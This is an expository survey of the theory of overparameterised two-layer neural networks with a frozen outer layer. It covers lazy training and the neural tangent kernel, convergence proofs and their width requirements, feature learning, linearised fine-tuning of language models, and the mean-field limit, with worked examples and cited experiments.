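# Overparameterised two-layer networks with a fixed outer layer: what they can and cannot tell us about deep learning

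## The model and the reasons for freezing its outer layer

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights gradually until the function's outputs agree with a set of examples. Networks in everyday use have many layers and billions of weights, and the equations that govern their training are too complicated to solve. Theorists therefore also study much smaller networks, including one with only two layers of weights and many more neurons than its task needs. Training changes only the inner layer of this network, while the outer layer keeps its starting values.

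Researchers can calculate several things about this network that they can usually only observe in large models, including convergence to zero training error, feature discovery, overfitting and scaling laws. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare solvable models of this sort to the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve exactly and use to build intuition about harder cases. They also concede that each nonlinear solvable model captures only part of how networks learn, and that no common framework yet connects these parts.

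### The network and its training

The network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns a single number:

f(x) = c Σ a_r σ(w_r·x), summed over the neurons r = 1, …, m.

Each of the m neurons has a weight vector w_r, which is, like x, a list of d numbers. The product w_r·x measures how far the input extends along the direction of w_r. The activation σ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to this product. The output weight a_r sets how much the neuron adds to the total, and the constant c sets the overall scale. The vectors w_r make up the inner layer and the numbers a_r the outer layer. Without σ, the expression would be a linear function of x, however many neurons it had.

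Three activations are common in this literature. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is σ(z) = max(0, z), so a ReLU neuron outputs zero on half of all inputs and is linear on the other half. The error function, erf, is a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and is convenient because its averages over Gaussian inputs have closed forms. The quadratic activation is σ(z) = z².

The training data are n pairs (x_i, y_i) of an input and its correct output, or label. The usual measure of failure is the squared loss,

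L = (1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i))², summed over the examples i = 1, …, n.

Its value on the training data is the training error. The test error is the same squared difference averaged over new pairs from the same source. Gradient descent lowers L by repeatedly moving the weights a short step in the direction of steepest decrease. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely short steps, which turns the procedure into a differential equation. With the outer layer frozen, that equation is

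dw_r/dt = (2c/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i)) a_r σ'(w_r·x_i) x_i,

where σ' is the slope of σ. A neuron with a positive output weight and a rising activation thus moves towards inputs on which the network's output is too low and away from inputs on which it is too high. A ReLU neuron ignores inputs for which its own response is zero. Gradient flow is an idealisation, but Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, note that it often approximates ordinary gradient descent well at reasonable step sizes.

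In many studies, a second network with fixed weights, called the teacher, generates the labels, and the network being trained is called the student. Because the teacher's weight vectors are known, researchers can check whether the student's weight vectors point in the same directions.

### Three meanings of "overparameterised"

"Overparameterised" usually means that the network has more trainable parameters than training examples. With a frozen outer layer, a network with m neurons and d-dimensional inputs has md trainable parameters, so 50 neurons on 100-dimensional inputs have 5,000, well above the number needed to exceed 1,000 examples. Fitting n examples exactly then means solving n equations in more than n unknowns, and one expects a whole surface of solutions instead of a single point. Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe a popular hypothesis that gradient descent succeeds on non-convex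 problems because this surface passes close to most starting points, so the parameters only have to move a short distance. They stress that counting parameters proves nothing by itself, because the surplus does not help if the output depends on only k of the parameters and k is smaller than n.

In teacher–student work, a student is overparameterised if it has more neurons than its teacher, regardless of the number of training examples. Many calculations assume an unlimited supply of examples. A student with 200 neurons on two-dimensional inputs has 400 inner weights. If it is trained on a million examples from a three-neuron teacher, it is heavily overparameterised relative to the teacher but not relative to the data.

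The word can also refer to infinite width, the limit in which m grows without bound. How fast m grows relative to n and d matters a great deal. In *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, Moniri and Hassani (2026) distinguish networks much wider than both n and d, networks much narrower than d, and networks whose width grows in proportion to both. They favour the proportional case, arguing that narrow networks are unlike modern systems and that the widest ones tend to reduce to methods with fixed features.

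### Freezing the inner layer or the outer one

Freezing either layer simplifies the problem, but the two choices simplify it very differently.

Suppose we train only the outer weights a_r and leave the inner weights at their random starting values. The quantities σ(w_r·x) are then fixed functions of the input, and the output is a weighted sum of them. This makes the squared loss convex in the a_r, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. This random-features model is ordinary linear regression on m random features, and it reaches zero training error if the network is wide enough.

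The drawback is that the features never adapt to the data. Moniri and Hassani state that when m, n and d grow in proportion, the model learns only the linear part of the target, even though it can represent nonlinear functions. If the labels follow x₁ + (x₁² − 1), where x₁ is the first coordinate of a Gaussian input, a random-features network learns x₁ but not x₁² − 1.

If we instead freeze the a_r and train the w_r, the loss is no longer convex, as an example with one-dimensional inputs shows. Two ReLU neurons with output weights 1 and c = 1 fit the target |x| exactly when their inner weights are (1, −1), because max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|. Swapping the neurons gives (−1, 1), which fits equally well. The midpoint of these two solutions is (0, 0), where the output is zero for every x. The loss is therefore higher at the midpoint than at either solution, which is impossible for a convex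 function.

The non-convexity in this example comes from the neurons being interchangeable, which also makes the model tractable. When all the a_r are equal, neurons differ only in their vectors w_r, so the network's state is an unordered collection of m points in d-dimensional space. (For very wide networks, theorists replace this collection with a probability distribution.) Freezing the outer layer also removes a redundancy. In a ReLU network with both layers free, one can double a_r and halve w_r without changing the function, so each neuron has a continuous family of equivalent settings.

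In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) study targets that depend on the input only through k hidden directions. The number of equations describing the training dynamics grows with the number of neurons, but if all output weights start equal, the system reduces to equations for k + 3 functions, whatever the number of neurons. They also use equal initial weights when the output layer is trained, because the weights then evolve together.

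In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026), the student's only trainable parameters are two vectors and the teacher also has two directions, so a few angles and lengths describe the entire training process. From a small initialisation, both student vectors first turn towards the line that bisects the teacher's directions. They then split apart, and each settles on a different teacher direction.

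### What a frozen outer layer cannot express

If every output weight is 1 and c is positive, a ReLU network is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it can never output a negative number. Each term is also convex in x, so their sum is convex and the network cannot represent a function with a peak. Similarly, a network with quadratic activation and equal positive output weights can only represent nonnegative quadratic forms.

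*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Du et al., 2018) sets each output weight a_r to +1 or −1 with equal probability and keeps it fixed during training. The output is then the difference of two sums, so it can be positive or negative and curve upward or downward. With ReLU, fixing the output weights this way doesn't restrict which functions the network can represent, provided there are enough neurons of each sign. Since max(0, z) scales in proportion to z for positive factors, a neuron with output weight 5 computes the same function as one with output weight 1 and an inner vector five times as long. The inner layer can therefore account for the size of any output weight, but the outer layer must supply the sign.

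With erf, by contrast, changing w_r can make up for the sign of an output weight but not for a large size. Erf is odd, so flipping w_r negates the unit's output, and units can contribute with either sign even if all the output weights are equal. But erf never exceeds 1, so lengthening w_r cannot replace a large output weight, and the network's output stays below cm if every a_r is 1.

Some analyses also hold every inner vector at length one, which prevents a ReLU network from rescaling its inner weights to compensate for the frozen outer ones. The size of the output weights then limits what the network can fit. Montanari and Urbani use this constraint, and in their calculation for labels of pure noise, a network with frozen output weights below a certain threshold never reaches zero training error, however long it trains. Gradient descent won't necessarily find every function a network can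 represent, and freezing the outer layer can change the course of training even where it doesn't reduce what the network can represent.

### How far each neuron has to move

The constant c largely determines whether the inner layer learns anything. The two standard choices are c = 1/√m and c = 1/m, and a short calculation shows the difference. It assumes output weights of ±1, inputs of length about 1, and starting weights for which w_r·x is also about 1.

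If each vector w_r moves by a small amount Δw_r, the output at x changes by approximately

Δf ≈ c Σ a_r σ'(w_r·x) (Δw_r·x).

One might expect the positive and negative a_r to cancel here. They do not, because gradient descent has already taken the signs into account. For a single training example, the equation for dw_r/dt makes Δw_r proportional to a_r σ'(w_r·x) x times the current error. Substituting this into the sum gives terms that contain a_r² and σ'(w_r·x)², which are never negative. All the neurons push the output the same way. If each moves a distance δ, the output changes by about cmδ, so changing it by 1 requires

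δ ≈ 1/(cm).

With c = 1/√m, each neuron moves about 1/√m, and these many small shifts add up to a change of about 1 in the output. To produce the same change with c = 1/m, each neuron must move about 1, a distance comparable to its initial size.

The next term in the expansion, which measures how far the network departs from a linear function of its weights, has size of about cmδ². Since cmδ is about 1, this is simply δ. (A ReLU has no curvature away from its kink, but a fraction of about δ of the neurons cross the kink, which gives the same answer.)

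| | c = 1/√m | c = 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the start, with random signs | about 1 | about 1/√m |
| Movement per neuron that changes the output by 1 | about 1/√m | about 1 |
| The same for 10,000 neurons | 0.01 | 1 |
| Departure from the linear approximation | about 1/√m | about 1 |

The first row gives another reason for random signs. With equal positive outer weights, ReLU and c = 1/√m, the terms would not cancel, and the initial output would be about √m.

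In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) called training lazy when the network stays close to its linear approximation until training stops. Their general criterion compares how quickly the loss falls with how quickly the network's gradient changes. For two-layer networks whose initial outputs average to zero, it gives a bound of order 1/√m + 1/(cm), and training is lazy when this bound is small. If the scale makes cm grow with the width, training therefore becomes lazy once the network is wide enough. They attribute lazy training more to the choice of scale than to the number of parameters.

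In the lazy regime the neural tangent kernel governs training. This kernel measures the similarity of two inputs x and x' by the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at those inputs. With a frozen outer layer it is

K(x, x') = c² (x·x') Σ a_r² σ'(w_r·x) σ'(w_r·x').

As long as the w_r barely move, K keeps its initial value. The network then amounts to linear regression on the fixed quantities σ'(w_r·x) x, which give md random features, compared with m when the inner layer is frozen instead. So a lazy network with a frozen outer layer is also a random-features model, and it loses the main advantage of training the inner layer.

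The alternative is feature learning, in which the inner weights move enough to change which inputs the neurons respond to. Feature learning is harder to analyse. *Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks* (2025) describes the existing convergence results for the 1/m scaling as mostly qualitative, without explicit rates, whereas Du and colleagues proved exponentially fast convergence under 1/√m.

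*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) objects to the blanket statement that the tangent-kernel limit learns no features, partly because regression with that kernel can fit complex functions. The statement is true under the definition of "feature" used here, but it is only about the neurons and leaves open how complicated a function the network can fit with its initial features.

The other qualification is that the calculation held the number of outputs fixed while m grew. If the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, each neuron must help fit far more examples. Montanari and Urbani find that under the equivalent of the 1/√m scaling, the neurons first move about 1/√m, as predicted, and later move a distance of order 1. In their model, the later movement does not improve prediction because it is at right angles to the hidden direction on which the labels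 depend, so the training error falls while the test error stays the same. Large movement is necessary for feature learning, but it does not guarantee that the features are useful.

The same scale also separates the two regimes in deeper networks. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) derives this for a three-layer linear network. Once training is stable and every layer contributes, one free setting remains, which determines how the change in a hidden layer's activity grows with width. Each neuron's activity changes by about one over the square root of the width at the lazy end, and by about 1 at the feature-learning end. To reach the feature-learning end, the network's outputs must start out small.

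### Two hundred neurons and a teacher with three

Simon and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a 200-neuron ReLU student, a three-neuron teacher and two-dimensional inputs, so that every weight vector can be plotted. They write the student's scale as c = α/m and train the student at two values of α. At α = 0.1, the student's weight vectors grow considerably and gather around the directions of the teacher's neurons. At α = 30 they hardly move, although the loss still falls.

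Here the estimate δ ≈ 1/(cm) becomes 1/α, which predicts a movement of about 0.03 at the large scale and about 10 at the small one. The second value is too large for a calculation that assumed small steps, but its order of magnitude explains the observed behaviour. At this width, the 1/√m scaling corresponds to α ≈ 14 and the 1/m scaling to α = 1, so one run lies somewhat above these standard choices and the other somewhat below.

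The experiment reproduces one by Chizat and colleagues, who trained both layers and varied the size of the initial weights instead of a separate multiplier. In their two-dimensional version, with 20 neurons and 15 training points, the student reached the teacher's directions only when the initial weights were small, although the training error came close to zero either way. The contrast is therefore an effect of scale and does not depend on freezing the outer layer.

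Two-dimensional experiments are easy to draw but provide little evidence about prediction, so they also measured the test error on 100-dimensional inputs. With 50 neurons and 1,000 examples, this error rose as the initial weights grew, until it levelled off at the error of the linearised network. When they widened the student, it generalised poorly under the 1/√m scaling, but its test error stayed close to zero under 1/m.

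Learning from a three-neuron teacher rewards finding a few directions, but learning from real data may not. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) trained networks with three hidden layers to classify images of clothing, and varied an output multiplier over eleven orders of magnitude. The boundary between the regimes matched the calculation for shallow networks. It fell at a multiplier of about 1/√m, which combines with the usual 1/√m to give a total scaling of 1/m. But their fully connected networks generally predicted better in the lazy regime. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small shared filters, did better with feature learning on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

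## Reaching zero training error with weights that barely move

Large networks usually reach zero training error, even when random labels replace the true ones. The number of parameters does not explain why gradient descent reaches zero error on a non-convex loss. Du and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent trains a two-layer ReLU network with frozen output weights to zero error if the network is wide enough.

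In the theorem, c = 1/√m, the signs are random as described earlier, and the initial inner weights come from a standard Gaussian distribution. The inputs have length one, no two are parallel, and the labels are bounded. The theorem doesn't require the labels to be related to the inputs, so it also covers random labels. "Overparameterised" here means m exceeds a high power of n.

### Following the predictions instead of the weights

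The weights follow complicated paths, so Du and colleagues track the n predictions u_i = f(x_i) instead. Call a neuron active on x_i if w_r·x_i ≥ 0. The gradient of u_i with respect to w_r is then a_r x_i/√m if the neuron is active on x_i, and zero otherwise. For this network, the gradient-flow equation given earlier becomes

dw_r/dt = (1/√m) Σ_j (y_j − u_j) a_r x_j, summed over the examples j on which neuron r is active.

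(The loss here is half the sum of the squared errors instead of their mean, which only changes the unit of time.) By the chain rule, du_i/dt is the product of these two expressions, summed over the neurons. Each term contains a_r² = 1, so the random signs drop out:

du/dt = H(t)(y − u),

H_ij(t) = (x_i·x_j) × (the fraction of neurons active on both x_i and x_j at time t).

The matrix H is the neural tangent kernel evaluated at every pair of training inputs. An error on one example changes the prediction on another more strongly if the two inputs point in similar directions and activate many of the same neurons.

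If H were constant, this equation would be linear and easy to solve. Each eigenvector of H is a pattern of errors across the training set, and that pattern would shrink exponentially at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. As long as the smallest eigenvalue was positive, every error would go to zero, even though the loss is non-convex in the weights.

At the start of training, H is an average over m random neurons, so in a wide network it is close to its expected value H∞. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, give this matrix in closed form:

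H∞_ij = (x_i·x_j)(π − θ_ij)/(2π),

where θ_ij is the angle between x_i and x_j. Its least eigenvalue is λ0, and Du and colleagues prove that λ0 is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. Some such condition is unavoidable, because no network can fit two different labels on the same input.

### Two inputs 60 degrees apart

Two unit inputs at an angle of π/3 have x_1·x_2 = 1/2. The off-diagonal entry of H∞ is (1/2)(2π/3)/(2π) = 1/6. Each diagonal entry is 1/2, because the angle between an input and itself is zero. The eigenvalues are therefore 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 and 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, and λ0 = 1/3.

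The eigenvector (1, 1) has the larger eigenvalue and (1, −1) has the smaller one. Suppose both predictions start at zero. If both labels are 1, the errors shrink as exp(−2t/3), because correcting one prediction also moves the other towards its label. If the labels are 1 and −1, correcting one prediction moves the other away from its label, and the errors shrink only as exp(−t/3). As the angle between the inputs approaches zero, so does λ0, and opposite labels take longer to fit.

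A constant kernel also determines what the network predicts on new inputs. If the output starts at zero, training converges to kernel regression,

f(x) = Σ α_i K(x, x_i), with α = (H∞)⁻¹y,

where K is given by the same formula as H∞ but accepts any pair of inputs. With both labels equal to 1, each α_i is 3/2, and the prediction for the unit input halfway between the two examples is about 1.08.

### Why few neurons switch on or off

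H changes during training only when a neuron switches on or off for some input. Suppose no weight vector has moved further than R from its starting point. Since x_i has length one, neuron r can have switched on or off for x_i only if |w_r·x_i| was below R at the start. The initial value of w_r·x_i is a standard Gaussian, so the probability of this is at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R. If no weight vector has moved further than 0.01, we should expect fewer than 1% of the on–off states to have changed.

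Du and colleagues add up the possible changes over all n² entries of H. They find that the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ0/2 if every neuron stays within a distance of order δλ0/n² of where it started, where δ is the theorem's allowed probability of an unlucky initialisation.

The remaining step is to show that the neurons do stay this close. Each neuron's speed is at most √n/√m times the size of the current error vector. If the error shrinks exponentially, the total distance is finite, and it is at most of order

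√n ‖y − u(0)‖/(√m λ0).

The argument may look circular, since it uses the small movement of the weights to show that the error shrinks quickly, and the quickly shrinking error to show that the weights barely move. We can avoid the circularity by looking at the first time some neuron reaches the permitted distance. Until then H is well behaved, so the error shrinks exponentially and the neuron travels no further than the bound above. If m is large enough, that bound is smaller than the permitted distance, so no neuron ever reaches that distance.

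The width requirement comes from comparing the two distances. The initial squared error ‖y − u(0)‖² is of order n/δ, and the comparison gives

m of order n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³) or more.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error then satisfies

‖y − u(t)‖² ≤ exp(−λ0 t) ‖y − u(0)‖² at all times t.

The guaranteed rate would be twice as fast if H stayed constant at H∞, but the proof halves it to allow for changes in H. The same width suffices for ordinary gradient descent with steps of order λ0/n², and training both layers increases the required width by only a logarithmic factor.

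### How wide is wide enough?

For n = 1,000 and λ0 = δ = 0.1, the proof requires 10¹⁸/(10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) = 10²⁵ neurons, ignoring constant factors. Simon and colleagues put modern systems at hundreds of billions of parameters, so this network would need more than ten trillion times as many neurons as those systems have weights, to fit only a thousand examples. The number is so large because the proof allows each neuron to move no further than about 10⁻⁸ with these values, and the movement shrinks only as 1/√m.

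Du and colleagues chose simple probability inequalities to keep the proof short, and expected others to lower the required width. Their experiment used 1,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions, with pure noise as labels. Over 100 steps of gradient descent, wider networks converged faster, a smaller share of their on–off states switched, and their weights moved less. This agrees with the theory, but the inputs are favourable to it, because random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular and the closed form then gives a λ0 close to 1/4.

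Later proofs need far fewer neurons, but they are hard to rank because they use different measures of how difficult the data is. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2019) requires about n⁸/φ⁴ neurons for a two-layer network, where φ measures how well separated the inputs are. Early requirements for deep networks were much larger. *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* (2022) lists a 2018 requirement that grows as n²⁶L³⁸, where L is the number of layers.

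For two-layer networks with fixed random signs and squared loss, Song and Yang reduced the power of n in the required width to four in 2019. *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* (2022) improves on that by starting the weight vectors in identical pairs. *Quadratic number of nodes is sufficient to learn a dataset* (2019) reaches n², or a million neurons for 1,000 examples, ignoring factors other than n. The same paper notes that gradient descent easily finds zero-loss solutions at much smaller widths than the first theorem requires, and that this still lacked a mathematical explanation.

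The required width falls most if we ask for correct classification and assume that the labels suit the kernel. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, prove that a width growing only as a power of log n is then enough. Their result depends on the margin with which the limiting kernel separates the two classes. This margin differs between true and random labels, so the result helps less with the original puzzle of why networks fit any labels at all.

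### True labels and random labels

The theorem of Du and colleagues gives the same rate for every set of labels, whereas real networks fit random labels more slowly than true ones. The example with two inputs already contains the reason, and Arora and colleagues turned it into a general formula. For a wide network with small initial weights, the error after k steps of size η is approximately

‖y − u(k)‖ ≈ √( Σ_i (1 − ηλ_i)²ᵏ (v_i·y)² ),

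where λ_i and v_i are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of H∞. Labels that lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are quick to fit.

They checked this on two classes of handwritten digits from MNIST and two classes of photographs from CIFAR, with 10,000 training images each and 10,000 neurons. The eigenvalues of H∞ decreased quickly. The true labels lay mainly along the top eigenvectors, whereas random labels spread almost evenly over all of them. Gradient descent fitted the true labels faster than the random ones, and it was slowest on labels constructed along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

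The same matrix yields a bound on the test error. For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the prediction, the expected loss on new data is at most about

√( 2 yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y / n ).

The quantity yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y is approximately the total squared distance the inner weights move during training. Each neuron moves very little in a wide network, but the sum of the m squared movements settles at a value that depends only on the data. A network whose weights stay within a given distance of their random starting values can represent only a limited range of functions, which limits how badly it can overfit. The width m does not appear in the resulting bound on overfitting, which would otherwise be useless for such wide networks.

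In the example with two inputs, yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y is 3 for equal labels and 6 for opposite ones. When Arora and colleagues replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones in their image experiments, the bound and the test error rose roughly together. The bound can be computed from the training data alone, so it separates learnable labels from unlearnable ones before training.

The bound also shows which functions the network can learn in this regime. If the labels follow (β·x)ᵖ with p equal to 1 or an even number, √(yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y) is at most 3p‖β‖ᵖ, however many examples there are. The result excludes odd powers above the first because the network has no bias terms, so the expansion of H∞ in powers of x_i·x_j contains only the first power and even ones.

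The length of β matters a great deal in high dimensions. For unit inputs in d dimensions, β·x is typically about ‖β‖/√d, so β must have length about √d for the labels to be of order 1. The bound then becomes small only when n is well above dᵖ. In 100 dimensions, ignoring constants, n must be well above 100 for a linear target and well above 10,000 for a quadratic one. Similar lower limits on the number of examples apply to kernel methods in general.

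The proof also requires the scale of the initial weights to shrink at least as fast as λ0δ/n, so larger datasets need smaller initial weights. Kim, Lozano and Yang (2020), in *A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks*, identify this dependence on scale as a flaw in the original results and give a tighter analysis to fix it.

### Do real image classifiers train this way?

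The theorem shows one way a network can reach zero training error. To test whether image classifiers reach it this way, Chizat and colleagues forced standard convolutional networks into the lazy regime and measured their accuracy. They multiplied the output of VGG-11, a common image classifier, by a factor α and divided the loss by α² to compensate. As α rose from 1 to 10⁷, test accuracy on CIFAR10 dropped substantially and then levelled off.

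Because theory predicts lazy behaviour in very wide networks, the researchers also widened VGG-11 eightfold and a second classifier, ResNet-18, sevenfold. They trained each network both normally and in the lazy regime. In the lazy regime, they confirmed that essentially every neuron stayed active on the same inputs throughout training.

| Widened network on CIFAR10 | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
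|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy training | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-18, lazy training | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks did worse than earlier linear methods with fixed features, which reach 82% to 84% accuracy. They also failed to fit the training set, although the theory of lazy training predicts zero training error. Chizat and colleagues attribute this failure to poor conditioning, meaning that some eigenvalues of the linearised problem are so small that the corresponding errors hardly shrink in any practical time. The guaranteed rate exp(−λ0 t) still holds in principle, but it is very slow when λ0 is nearly zero.

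Part of the gap is therefore a failure of optimisation and doesn't reflect what the kernel could achieve at convergence. Chizat and colleagues cite a linearised network whose specially designed architecture avoids the conditioning problem. It reaches 77.4%, still about 12 points below the ordinary VGG-11.

The ranking of two methods may reverse with more data, so Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how quickly test error falls as the training set grows. Their task was to tell dogs from horses in synthetic images resembling CIFAR10. They fitted the error as n^(−β), where n is the training set size and a larger β means faster improvement. β was 0.307 for a convolutional network, 0.213 for its infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for the kernel of the actual finite network at initialisation. At these rates, halving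 the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network, 26 times for the infinite-width kernel and 42 times for the finite one.

Vyas and colleagues used the scaling under which these networks provably become kernel methods at infinite width, so the gap shows how far practical widths are from that limit. Networks with first layers of 16 and 1,024 channels had nearly the same exponent, 0.276 and 0.279. When they widened the network with the training set fixed at 4,000 images, test error first fell and then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. They point out that the equivalence applies when the width far exceeds the number of examples, whereas in practice it is usually the other way round.

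All their networks could reach zero training error, but the kernels kept changing throughout most of training, so the proof's central condition, an almost constant H, did not hold. Vyas and colleagues do not claim that the gap appears on every dataset, and the fully connected networks of Geiger and colleagues generally predicted better when lazy. For convolutional image classifiers, though, laziness is a poor explanation of both the fitting and the accuracy.

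### Fine-tuning language models

The linear approximation may be more accurate when training starts from pretrained weights rather than random ones. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models stay in a nearly linear regime during fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a narrower task.

The lazy-training criterion of Chizat and colleagues suggests why. For the squared loss, they show that training is lazy when

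‖h(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖/‖Dh(w₀)‖²

is small. Here h(w₀) is the model's initial output, y* the target, and Dh and D²h the first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. The first factor is the initial error. A pretrained model that already does fairly well on a task has little left to correct, so it can finish before the curvature matters.

This would also explain a finding by Malladi and colleagues, described in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026). Malladi and colleagues proved that fine-tuning can follow a fixed kernel under certain conditions, and found that a meaningful prompt was critical, presumably because it makes the new task resemble what the model has already learned. However, their experiments did not always show linear behaviour.

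Rahimi Afzal and colleagues make the linearity more reliable by adding a penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained weights. Without the penalty, their bound on how far the weights move grows in proportion to training time. With it, the bound levels off. In their experiments with LoRA, a method that trains only small low-rank corrections to the weight matrices, the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel correlated strongly with the fine-tuned model's performance. One can compute these eigenvalues before fine-tuning begins.

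This does not fully support the claim in their title. A penalty that keeps the weights near their initial values makes any smooth model more linear, and too strong a penalty harms performance. Their bound on the difference between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation also keeps growing with training time. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) adds a check for lazy behaviour on LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, but its theory covers only a regime defined at the model's output head.

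Even if fine-tuning is nearly linear, its kernel is very different from H∞, because it comes from features the model learned during pretraining rather than from random neurons. Vyas and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1,000 and about a million images, then used each trained network's kernel to fit 500 examples. The more images the network had trained on, the better its kernel performed. So a linear account of fine-tuning doesn't explain how the model learned the useful features in the first place.

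### Convergence with features that move

The proof of Du and colleagues needs H to keep a positive least eigenvalue, and they ensure this by keeping every neuron almost still. Caron, Ayed and colleagues (2023), in *Over-parameterised Shallow Neural Networks with Asymmetrical Node Scaling*, found that it is enough for part of the network to stay still. They freeze the output weights at unequal sizes, so that neuron j contributes

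√λ_j a_j σ(w_j·x/√d), with λ_j = γ/m + (1 − γ)p_j.

The signs a_j are random as before, and the p_j are fixed nonnegative shares that sum to 1. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the total scale the neurons share equally. At γ = 1 every output weight has size 1/√m, as in the original theorem.

If γ = 1/2, m = 10,000 and the first neuron gets the whole unequal share, its output weight has size about 0.71, while every other neuron's has size about 0.007. Gradient flow moves each neuron at a speed proportional to its output weight, so the first neuron can move about 100 times as far as the rest. Widening the network slows the other neurons further, but the first can still move.

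The convergence proof splits the kernel matrix into two parts, one from the equal shares and one from the unequal shares. The first part behaves like the kernel in the original theorem and hardly changes, so its least eigenvalue stays positive. The second part may change a lot, but it is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, so adding it cannot lower the least eigenvalue. The whole matrix therefore keeps a positive least eigenvalue, and the training error falls at least as fast as exp(−γκt/2), where κ is the counterpart of λ0. Caron and colleagues conclude that training converges whenever γ > 0 and that features change in the infinite-width limit if and only if γ < 1, so both happen when 0 < γ < 1.

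A small γ lowers the guaranteed convergence rate and increases the required width, which grows as 1/γ² and still contains a term in n⁶ for ReLU.

"Feature learning" also has a weak meaning in this theorem. Caron and colleagues establish it by showing that the average change in each neuron's weights at the first step does not vanish as m grows. The random sign of a_j cancels the labels' contribution to that average, so the calculation proves that the large neurons move, but not that they move towards anything useful for the task.

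The evidence for usefulness comes from their experiments with networks of 2,000 neurons. On simulated data, networks with γ = 1 trained fastest and their weights barely changed. Networks with γ = 1/2 also came close to zero training error, but their weights changed considerably. On several real datasets, Caron and colleagues then removed neurons, starting with the least important, and networks with smaller γ kept a lower error as more were removed. When they used the outputs of only a few of the most important neurons as features for a new network, the features from networks with smaller γ again gave lower errors.

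## Infinitely many neurons treated as a distribution

The convergence proofs so far keep all or part of the network almost still. With c = 1/m and every output weight equal to 1, every neuron has to move a distance of about 1, so those proofs no longer apply. In 2018 several groups found another way to analyse this network,

f(x) = (1/m) Σ σ(w_r·x).

Since the neurons are interchangeable, all that matters is what share of them lies in each region of weight space. Call this distribution ρ. In an infinitely wide network the sum becomes an average over ρ,

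f(x) = ∫ σ(w·x) dρ(w),

and training moves ρ. This is the mean-field limit. "Overparameterised" here means that m is very large or infinite, and most of the theorems also assume an unlimited supply of examples.

### How one neuron moves

Write E for the average over all examples. Expanding the squared loss gives

L = E[y²] − (2/m) Σ_r A(w_r) + (1/m²) Σ_r Σ_s U(w_r, w_s),

A(w) = E[y σ(w·x)], U(w, w') = E[σ(w·x) σ(w'·x)].

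A(w) measures how well the response of a neuron at w matches the labels, and U(w, w') measures how much the responses of two neurons overlap. The factor 1/m in the output makes each neuron's gradient small, so we speed up time by a factor of m/2 to compensate. A neuron at w then has the velocity

dw/dt = ∇A(w) − ∫ ∇U(w, w') dρ(w'),

where both gradients are with respect to w. The term ∇A attracts the neuron to positions where its response matches the labels. The integral is the interaction with the other neurons, and it pushes the neuron away from positions where they already produce the same response.

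Any one neuron contributes only a share 1/m to this integral, so in the limit the velocity depends on nothing but w and ρ. Neurons at the same place move together, and ρ flows like a fluid:

∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρv), where v is the velocity above.

A small example makes this concrete. Take two-dimensional Gaussian inputs, the quadratic activation σ(z) = z² and the labels y = x₁², where x₁ and x₂ are the coordinates of the input. If the initial weights have the same distribution in every direction, the velocity works out as

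dw₁/dt = (6 − 6p − 2q) w₁, dw₂/dt = (2 − 2p − 6q) w₂,

where p and q are the averages of w₁² and w₂² over all neurons. The network's output is px₁² + qx₂². From small initial weights, w₁ grows at a rate of 6 and w₂ at a rate of only 2. As p approaches 1, w₂ shrinks again, and the output approaches x₁².

### Convex in the distribution, but not in the weights

Mixing two distributions mixes their outputs in the same proportions, so f is linear in ρ. The squared loss is convex in f, so it is also convex in ρ, but it is not convex in the weights. In the earlier example with two ReLU neurons, averaging the weights of two exact solutions gave a network whose output is zero. Both solutions have the same distribution, with half the neurons at 1 and half at −1, so averaging their distributions gives that same distribution.

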